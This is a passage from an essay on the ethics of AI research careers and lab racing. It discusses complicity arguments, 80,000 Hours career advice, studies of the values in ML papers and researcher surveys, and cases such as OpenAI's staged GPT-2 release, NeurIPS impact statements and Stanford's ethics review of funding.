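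If Kutz is right, a researcher can't escape accountability by arguing that someone else would take her job. But on his view she is to blame only if the company is doing something wrong, which is the question the replaceability argument was meant to avoid. His view also needs limits, since a cook in the company's canteen contributes to the work too, and hardly anyone would hold him as responsible as the person who designs the training method.

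Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worries that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves but leave others worse off. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. A visitor who refuses keeps his integrity, but 19 more people die than if he had agreed.

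Glover's worry about keeping one's hands clean applies only when refusing makes things worse. If an engineer turns down a job and someone equally good takes it, her refusal harms nobody. Refusing could do harm if she would have been more careful than her replacement, but then it isn't true that someone else would do the same work anyway.

Glover mainly asks what a person should do, and Kutz asks what she must answer for, so both can be partly right. Even if refusing might change nothing, a researcher who takes part could still owe the people at risk an explanation.

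### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours invited 22 people to give the advice quoted earlier about jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 did. The table groups those 11 by their main reason, though several gave more than one.

| Main reason | Experts | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person adds little, and can gain useful skills or influence | 3 | Often take the job |
| The effect depends on the work, the job or how widely the results spread | 4 | Judge each case, with varying degrees of suspicion |
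| Capabilities are already too far ahead of safety | 3 | Avoid such work, though one would allow some of it in secret |
| Leading companies need to trust one another | 1 | Take the job if you can increase that trust |

The reasons people gave are more informative than these numbers, which can't show how common each opinion is. 80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views, half of them didn't reply, and the answers are more than two years old.

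One expert who favoured taking such jobs estimated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would add only a six-thousandth, and the expert thought the benefits of having safety-minded people throughout the field were much larger. But a six-thousandth of a very large effect may still be large, as in the worked example, and the expert didn't measure the benefits. An opponent of such jobs replied, in effect, that the average is misleading because a few top researchers account for a large share of progress. The first expert also said the calculation doesn't apply to large companies or funders.

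In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours says that "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" towards transformative AI is a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions. It advises readers not to take jobs building more powerful models or working in marketing, sales or fundraising unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. It is much more favourable to jobs in safety research, security and governance, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

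80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument weak. A job offer is some evidence that a person will do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talented people, so hiring one more probably means that more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen anyway.

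80,000 Hours now also encourages staff at the leading companies to use their position. Its *What should you do next?* tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". People with rare expertise are hard to replace, so for the moment they could slow a company down by leaving, or get it to listen by threatening to leave.

Some people think nobody should do this work until there is a plan to make it safe. One of the eleven experts came close to this view and told readers to reject "paper-thin excuses" about how the work might someday help safety. The main advantage of a strict rule is that people don't have to trust their own calculations. Someone deciding whether to take a very well-paid job has a strong reason to overestimate the good she will do there, and once she joins, her unvested shares will make it harder to leave.

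A strict rule also has drawbacks. If it covered every job at these companies, it would remove the people who protect models from theft and test them for dangerous abilities. If only worried people followed it, the companies would have to rely on people who aren't worried, an objection that repeats the race argument on a small scale.

### When "better us than them" is a good reason

Suppose company A has one serious rival, B, and each must decide whether to race or stop. The table gives A's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. All four numbers are invented.

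| | B races | B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A races | 15% | 5% |
| A stops | 20% | 2% |

If B races, A should race too, because A is more careful and might get there first. But if B stops, A should also stop, so "better us than them" is a good reason for A to race only while B is racing.

The argument depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. If B would slow down and test its models properly once A had gone, the risk might be 14 per cent, and then A should stop, whatever B does. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. 80,000 Hours suggests that faster progress at one company could speed up others through competition and leaks, but the companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, which could slow the others down.

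A lab's influence on its rivals also matters. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. This counts in favour of staying at the frontier, but companies set these policies themselves and can change them when the race gets closer.

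B's managers can draw the same table with the names swapped, and they may sincerely believe that they are the careful ones. At least one of the two companies is wrong, so a company's belief in its own caution is poor evidence that it is the more careful one. One expert who replied to 80,000 Hours worried that if several teams trust themselves to hold back a dangerous system, the most over-optimistic team decides the outcome for everyone. If five teams each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging their system safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

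In the example, both companies race and accept a 15 per cent risk, although each would prefer that they both stop and face 2 per cent. This is a collective-action problem, in which people who each choose sensibly end up with a result that none of them wants. One company can't solve it by stopping on its own. Glover makes a similar point about a country that disarms because it would be good if every country did, and is then destroyed by one that didn't.

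A conditional commitment could solve this problem. A would publicly promise to stop if B did, and would let outsiders check. If B made the same promise, both could stop, and until then A would have given up nothing. Whether A should stop depends heavily on how much it trusts B. If q is the probability that B will really stop, A faces a risk of 20 − 18q per cent if it stops and 15 − 10q per cent if it races, so it should stop when q is above 62.5 per cent. This helps explain why one of the eleven experts judged jobs at AI companies by whether they would make the companies less suspicious of one another. The same expert advised anyone who found a way to bring AGI forward by six months not to tell her employer.

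The commitment also tests A's motives. If A wants the money or power that comes from winning, it may prefer to race even after B has stopped. In that case promises alone won't hold, and both companies must face a penalty for breaking them. A might have an honest reason to refuse, such as that nobody can check what B is doing, but it should then be able to say what kind of check would satisfy it. Company proposals to slow down together are useful only if they specify who must stop, what they must stop doing and who will check.

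With more companies, one that continues the work can undermine the agreement to stop. It would also take customers and staff from the companies that stopped, and they could fairly complain. Glover compares this unfairness to walking beside a car while others push it uphill, which makes their work harder.

A government can argue that a foreign rival would do the work anyway, but it can't argue this about two companies in its own country, because it could order both to stop. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, so a pause would need broad political support. No authority can order two countries to stop, so a government that stops has to rely on agreements and inspections. A government that justifies its work by pointing to a rival should keep checking whether that rival is still racing.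 The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and left when he learned that Germany was not building one.

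## Why do AI researchers seldom ask one another for a justification?

If the researcher with the cheaper training method submitted it to a conference, the reviewers would probably ask how much money it saves, what she compared it with and whether it works on larger models, but not why anyone should want training to be cheaper. Some people in the field do ask such questions, but the published papers lend some support to critics of AI research who sometimes claim that nobody does.

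### Reasons given in influential papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and noted every property that its authors treated as desirable, such as speed or fairness. They started with a short list of ethical principles and users' rights, and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how much it discussed possible harm.

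Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need. Another 17 named one without explaining how the work connected to it, 11 explained the connection to some extent, and 4 made a rigorous case. One paper discussed possible harm and one mentioned it in passing. The other 98 didn't mention it, including papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video. Two readers graded each of 40 papers and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harm on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

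The reasons authors did give were mostly technical. They treated performance as a virtue in 96 papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The cheaper training method would have been typical of the work in these papers. Only 15 per cent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources. Many gave evidence that greater efficiency lets people build larger systems, but none gave evidence that it would help people with little computing power or reduce carbon emissions.

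Researchers may think hard about consequences and still leave them out of a short conference paper. But they write these papers to persuade reviewers from their own field, so the omissions are good evidence of what they think reviewers don't require. The sample's age is a bigger weakness, because its newest papers date from 2019, the year before NeurIPS first required impact statements. The sample also consists of highly cited papers, which may not be typical.

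In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, tested word lists that detect ten values, and ran the lists on all the abstracts. Authors in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade.

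This is only a partial replication, because Jiang and colleagues did not grade how well authors justified their work. Birhane and colleagues had also warned that keyword searches pick up obvious values more readily than subtly expressed ones. Neither study covers papers written after ChatGPT came out, when the social effects of AI became much harder to overlook.

### What researchers say when someone asks

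Surveys suggest that many AI researchers think their work could do harm, which makes it harder to explain why they seldom ask one another for a justification. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 NeurIPS and ICML authors in autumn 2019 and received at least partial answers from 524 (17 per cent). Sixty-eight per cent wanted the field to give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing before they release work that might do harm.

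Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about researchers' responsibilities. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. About 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

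If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that AGI is too distant to worry about (77 + 42 − 100). These views are consistent if they expect weaker systems to cause a catastrophe. Some may also have agreed that researchers should be concerned because it sounded worthy, without letting it affect their work.

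Field's sample is small, and some of its safety researchers came from a fellowship he is affiliated with. But they were only about a tenth of the respondents, and the academics agreed with the statement about catastrophic risks slightly more strongly than the whole group. The much larger AI Impacts survey of December 2024, described in the first section, also found widespread concern.

So a researcher who asked a colleague to justify a project would often be asking someone who already had some worries. Several habits of the field make researchers less likely to ask.

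### Benchmarks and openness

A benchmark scores every method on the same test. If a new method beats the previous best score, reviewers can see that it is an achievement, whatever they think the method is for. This is useful because a student with no reputation can beat a famous laboratory, and reviewers with very different politics can agree about who won.

Benchmarks also let researchers skip the question of why a higher score would be good. Birhane and colleagues found that authors used words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. Some reviewers require a record score for publication. An author who argues that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, or that nobody should build a system that scores well on it, has no score to show these reviewers.

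Openness has a similar effect, because it expects people to explain why they are withholding something. Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share various parts of their work. One of the possible answers was that they "need a very strong reason not to share", but none was that they need a strong reason to publish. Eighty-four per cent of respondents said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model.

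Those priorities make sense for checking results, but they work badly for the cheaper training method, because its description is the part that would help every other developer. The field's usual standards would require the researcher to justify keeping the method secret but not publishing it.

Even if reviewers started asking about consequences, a researcher could avoid their questions by posting a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) complain in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that preprints let companies present their work as science without meeting the usual standards. Peer review wouldn't necessarily have helped, given what Birhane and colleagues found in papers that had passed it.

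Leading companies have since become more secretive, but this hasn't led researchers to start asking one another for a justification again. The companies hide methods to stay ahead of competitors, and outsiders can't ask about a method they have never heard of.

### General methods and later uses

The more general a method is, the easier it is to treat as neutral and to leave its ethics to whoever applies it. Someone who builds a missile guidance system knows what it is for, but someone who makes training cheaper can truthfully say that other people will decide what to train.

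The NeurIPS checklist allows this reasoning. In it, the conference says it expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", but asks authors to point out any "direct path" to negative applications. Authors can often answer in one sentence. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) states that the work has no societal impact, which is surprising for research on extreme events. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reports no obvious or direct links to potential harms.

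The second answer may well be right, and two papers can't show how most authors respond. The checklist's wording is also reasonable for a theorem or a small improvement in statistics. But a cheaper way to train any large model makes so many uses easier, including harmful ones, that it has no direct path to a particular harm. An author could therefore answer the checklist honestly without mentioning the harmful uses.

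Researchers put off deciding which kinds of generality are worth having, and for whom, and the decision gets harder once people have built products on the result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later.

### Responsibility further down the line

When research is used only later, responsibility for its uses can seem to arise only then. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an early study of developers in industry, found that they left the main responsibility to the user, even when they acted responsibly themselves. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored wider effects on society.

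*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a related finding by Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers for a 2023 paper. AI products have many parts, and the engineers took responsibility for the parts they controlled directly. For example, one company might train a model, a second adapt it for hospitals, a third sell the software, and a hospital use it to decide which patients to see first. Each organization can do its own job properly and assume that somebody else is thinking about the patients.

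When something goes wrong in such a chain, each participant can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and attributes it partly to poor record-keeping, which makes it hard to find out where the failure began or who could fix it.

Leaving some decisions to the deployer is sensible, because a hospital knows its patients and the people who trained the model don't, but it makes less sense for a flaw that only the original developer can find or repair. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* consulted experts who gave developers and governance actors the most responsibility and judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks. Developers who leave the main responsibility to users are therefore leaving it to one of the groups the experts considered most vulnerable.

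### Careers and money

A researcher who asks awkward questions about a colleague's project gains little. Universities and companies judge researchers partly by the papers they publish at conferences such as NeurIPS, and a better benchmark score helps get a paper accepted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that chasing top scores persists because it brings reputation and money, even though the scores are a poor guide to how well a system will work in practice. For instance, models may have seen the test questions in training, or developers may have tuned the models too closely to the test.

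The field's employers have also changed. According to Birhane and colleagues, 24 per cent of the influential papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author with a corporate affiliation, compared with 55 per cent of those from 2018 and 2019. Including papers with corporate funding raises the later figure to 79 per cent. Training the largest models takes computing power that even top universities can't afford, so researchers who want to study the most capable systems often depend on the companies that sell them.

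None of this proves that money keeps people quiet. Neither study compared the pay or promotion of researchers who raise ethical questions with that of researchers who don't, and academics with secure jobs don't seem to ask one another for a justification much either. Money probably has more effect on what people choose to work on than on whether they speak up. A company that pays for capability gains will employ many people who enjoy producing them, and they may never feel that they are holding anything back.

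### Is general intelligence a neutral goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues challenge these habits most directly. They want the field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal, and they list six "traps" that they say talk of AGI makes worse. These include generality debt and the impression that researchers agree about what AGI is, when their definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but press reports in late 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

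"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes several traps, of which the most relevant here is "presuming value-neutrality", or presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. Calling someone healthy involves a view about which conditions are good to be in. Defining machine intelligence likewise involves deciding which abilities count and how much.

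Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 at writing software and 40 at advising people who care for a sick relative, while system B scores 40 and 90. If software counts for 70 per cent of general intelligence and advice for 30 per cent, A wins by 75 to 55. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. No experiment can show which weights are correct, because they depend on what people want the machine for. Once a field has settled on weights and called the total "intelligence", raising that total looks like scientific progress, and hardly anyone asks for a reason to pursue it.

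Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field set more specific and more varied goals, and that more disciplines and communities have a say in choosing them. If the field must have a single overarching goal, they suggest benefiting human beings.

They consider one reply, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They credit a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they admit that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. But they object that the word has acquired a cultural meaning that no careful definition can remove, and that people who want AGI usually want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals.

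Defenders of general systems can also argue that generality respects differences in values. A farmer, a nurse and a novelist can each use the same model for their own purposes, and no committee has to decide in advance whose purpose matters most. I think this is a better reply, because it gives a reason to want generality. But the reason is an ethical one, so anyone who offers it has accepted that the goal needs an ethical justification. It also applies only to people who can use the system, not to those who are merely exposed to its risks.

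The proposal would have a limited effect on the most dangerous work. A company could stop mentioning AGI and adopt the specific goal of halving the cost of training, and the researcher's project would continue unchanged.

### Work that researchers do contest

AI researchers are capable of objecting to one another's work. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on three military and intelligence uses of AI. The table shows average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), and the last column covers only the people who opposed each use.

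| Use | Strongly opposed | Average | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Three-quarters of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would avoid it themselves, and 31 per cent of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but some had already acted. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the US Department of Defense with computer vision, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Fifty-nine per cent of survey respondents supported that decision and 9 per cent opposed it.

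Military logistics drew little opposition, although an army that can move fuel and ammunition more efficiently can also kill more people. The respondents seem to have reacted to how visible the killing was, and perhaps to who would control the technology. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, respondents who did research in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other companies, which may be one reason working for them seemed to need less explanation in 2019.

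Face recognition is a more mixed case, because some researchers were contesting the work while others published it in the usual way. By 2020 it was controversial enough for *Nature* to run Van Noorden's article *The ethical questions that haunt facial-recognition research*. Yet the influential papers on identifying people in images that Birhane and colleagues read, all from 2019 or earlier, didn't mention surveillance as a possible harm.

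Some people have treated even the decision to work on weapons as a private one. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) told colleagues that they could decide for themselves whether they were comfortable developing smart weapons, though he expected most of them at least to pause. He thought the less obvious dangers were harder to foresee and asked researchers to reflect on them individually. He also wanted researchers to be open with clients about their assumptions, but this falls short of expecting them to answer to one another.

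A newer dispute concerns AI that might be conscious. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) worry that researchers could create large numbers of conscious systems and make them suffer. They propose five principles on research aims, research procedures, knowledge sharing and public communication. They ask organisations to commit openly to such principles, including companies with no interest in consciousness, because whoever trains the most advanced models might create a conscious one by accident.

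Butlin and Lappas's proposal is their own and doesn't show that the field has adopted such a norm. They see little reason to think that any present system is conscious, and they accept that the theories on both sides are speculative. But they take the possibility seriously, partly because experts such as the philosopher David Chalmers do. Chalmers estimated at least a 25 per cent chance that today's language models would have conscious successors within a decade, though he warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. If such an uncertain estimate is a good enough reason to want principles in advance, so is a median estimate of 10 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

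In both disputes, researchers cannot easily pass the responsibility to someone else. An autonomous weapon is designed for its harmful use, and a conscious system could suffer in the laboratory before anyone used it. Neither is true of the cheaper training method, so a colleague who wanted to object to it would first have to show the many steps by which it leads to harm.

### Perhaps most of them have already decided

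The charitable explanation is that most AI researchers have thought about their work, concluded that it does good, and see nothing to defend. Doctors don't ask each other to justify curing people. This is probably right for much of the field. A team that improves a program for reading mammograms has an obvious justification, and repeating it in every paper would be tedious.

The earlier AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers gives this some support. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that a majority of them were optimistic. But between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent also gave at least a 10 per cent chance of consequences as bad as human extinction. A person can hold both views, just as a surgeon can recommend an operation that kills one patient in ten. But the surgeon would expect colleagues to ask about the risk, and would have to explain it to the patient.

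The optimism may also come partly from who becomes an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that surveys of the field may overrepresent people who are hopeful about its potential. People who think the work is harmful are less likely to train for it and more likely to leave, so broad agreement among researchers that it is beneficial is weaker evidence than it seems.

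Some researchers don't seem to have considered the arguments about AI's dangers, let alone rejected them. A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard of it, and the least concerned people tended to know least about ideas in AI safety. He suggests that better explanations would help. But the lack of concern could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

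Researchers who have weighed whether to do their work should be able to say fairly quickly what they counted for and against it. The researcher with the cheaper training method might answer that it will let universities and hospitals train models they can't afford now. That is a respectable reason, and a colleague could test it by asking which universities and hospitals have the chips to use the method.

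## What happened when a justification was demanded of AI researchers?

Between 2019 and 2021, a company, a conference and a university each tried making AI researchers explain in writing what harm their work might do. The published accounts describe delays and revisions but no abandoned projects. Other people have objected to the research itself or its speed, and by 2026 some of them held senior jobs at the companies doing the research.

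### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed uses it feared, such as misleading news stories, impersonation and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full version, the data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that other researchers could build a copy.

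OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. During those nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company signed agreements with four outside institutions to study the model and watched online forums for signs of abuse. Some people on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found nobody carrying out such a plan.

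The outside studies gave mixed results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In a Cornell University study, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the next-largest model's 6.72. OpenAI released the full model in November, citing the small difference as a reason, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

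That finding has at least three explanations. The delay may have given people time to prepare, the model may never have been very dangerous, or the most capable abusers may have gone undetected. Solaiman and colleagues admit that states are hard to monitor, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models.

Critics mostly attacked the secrecy. Crootof (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". EFF, a digital rights group, thought the company could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

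Vanya Cohen, who had helped to build and publish a copy of GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought GPT-2 was too easy to copy for the delay to achieve much, but that the delay might set a useful precedent.

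For a while, several other groups limited the release of their own language models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy of GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but decided not to because, according to Crootof, he wanted to help establish a norm of responsible release. Students at Brown later published their own copy anyway.

These people argued about whether OpenAI should share the model, and hardly at all about whether it should have trained it. OpenAI addressed the second question in one sentence of its announcement, writing that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It evidently thought control was not worth the slowdown. Dario Amodei, one of the announcement's seven authors, would himself call for a slower pace in 2026.

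Crootof also pointed out that a company can use safety as a pretext for keeping commercially valuable work secret. She suggested that the company could still be open about what a system can do and why it is withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. The next year OpenAI sold access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, without publishing the model. Selling access gave OpenAI customers as well as some control over misuse, which made its motives harder for outsiders to judge.

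### Advice about publishing

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to turn such experiences into general advice. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), it made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and get used to discussing its consequences. Their managers should review those consequences earlier and praise people who spot harmful ones. Conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

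The Partnership also wanted authors to report why they had done the work. It added that research can be worthwhile without an explicit social benefit. But for research with significant risks, such as a method of altering video that could produce fake pornography, it thought authors should name the legitimate uses, such as film effects. That comes close to asking for a justification, but only for the riskiest work and only just before publication. The white paper says little about whether anyone should have started or funded the work.

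The advice was voluntary, and researchers who followed it when others did not could end up worse off. On its project page, the Partnership on AI imagined a team that withholds its data for safety reasons and has its paper rejected by a conference that requires authors to publish all their data. It also imagined a company that delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without any.

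### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required all authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact", covering good and bad effects on society. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so.

The rules were unclear about what would happen to a paper with a worrying statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos found that the conference's published answers to authors ruled out rejecting a paper based only on its statement, but its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds (*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021). Reviewers could also send a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers.

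*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest just read "Not applicable". About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out. Opting out was more common in theory than in applications, as one would expect, but even there only 25 per cent did, compared with 2 per cent in applications.

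Authors tended to dwell on the benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" in each statement and 3.6 meaning "negative". They call this measure crude, since an author who mentions healthcare probably means it as a benefit even without using a positive word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found some that mentioned no harm. In others, authors claimed that the effects were hard to discuss because they depended on how people applied the work. Bias came up in 24 per cent of the 300 statements, privacy in 19 per cent and effects on workers in 6 per cent.

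The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. The conference gave the paper one of its best paper awards. The statement was exemplary by the standards of the exercise, which did not require researchers to explain why anyone should build a much stronger language model.

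Few authors put in that much effort. In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, which both studies cite, most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and many saw it as a burden. About one in six had asked someone else for help. Writing a statement could hardly have changed the current project, because the researchers had already finished it. None of this shows whether it changed anyone's next project, which would have been its most valuable effect.

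NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. The chairs of the 2021 conference wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist that covers reproducibility and limitations as well as harm to society, and said they wanted to place "minimal burden on authors". Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, and NeurIPS's guidelines allow them to add a sentence or two of explanation.

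The new system had some advantages, since authors saw the questions while they were writing and the chairs told reviewers to reward honesty about possible harms. But the chairs also accepted that authors would sometimes answer "no", and did not allow papers to be rejected for it. Any discussion of harm now counted toward the page limit, so it competed with the results for space, although authors got one extra page. Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, though the chairs could reject one in extreme cases.

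Ashurst and colleagues think one year with little guidance was too short a trial to judge what impact statements could achieve. They are right that authors might have got better at writing them with practice. But practice would not have given authors a stronger incentive to take the statements seriously, and Ashurst and colleagues themselves found that the process encouraged people to do as little as possible.

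### Stanford makes funding conditional

Crootof suggested in 2019 that funders could refuse to pay for research until they had seen a thorough assessment of its risks. Stanford University soon tried something similar with its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up with an institute that funds AI research. They describe the review and its first year in *ESR* (2021).

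They wanted to fill a gap in the existing rules. American universities have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal guidance, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model on existing data may not need the boards' approval.

Under the Stanford system, applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They propose principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The institute first chooses, on merit, the projects it would like to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read and comment on each proposal, and the institute releases no money until the review is complete.

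The second part of the statement was a response to early applicants, who had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues wanted them to do something about the risk.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and it asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, to test the system with varied groups of students, and to consult experts on fairness in education.

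Another team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. The researchers recognized that a repressive government or an employer might use it to spy on people, but they offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. After the panel pressed them, they agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this commitment, which might influence other engineers but would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

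The panel eventually supported all 41 projects. About two-thirds of the lead researchers on the small projects replied to a survey. Of those, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues point out that some people had applied because they liked the idea of the review, and that nobody had measured applicants' attitudes beforehand. Even so, the evidence that the review affected research is better than any for impact statements, because the tutoring team made specific commitments before it received the money.

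The panel could recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but regarded this as a last resort. It saw its job as helping researchers reduce harm, and people with that job seldom conclude that a project should not exist. A panel like this might ask the researcher with the cheaper training method to say who would get access to it. The panel would have much less influence if she worked for a company that could pay for the work itself.

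### Objecting to the work, or to its speed

Asking what would satisfy critics of AI research helps distinguish demands that often sound the same. A critic who objects to the pace might accept the same system in ten years, after more safety research, but one who objects to the work itself would still object then.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to the work. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists took it seriously as a possible treatment. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them, including anything that called for respect, understanding or love between people.

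Weizenbaum also thought researchers should avoid work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects unless it met a pressing human need that nothing else could meet. He demanded this justification from colleagues, asking what research on speech recognition was for. He predicted that it would mainly help governments listen in on conversations, because nobody else could afford it. He was wrong about the cost, and dictation has since helped many people who cannot type. But he had a point about surveillance, which is far easier when machines can transcribe calls.

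John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it moralistic and incoherent. His best point was that people in power can easily abuse moral demands that are passionate but vague. A rule against work that shows too little respect for human life could forbid almost anything, depending on who applied it. Weizenbaum gave examples but no procedure for deciding new cases, and the field continued without one.

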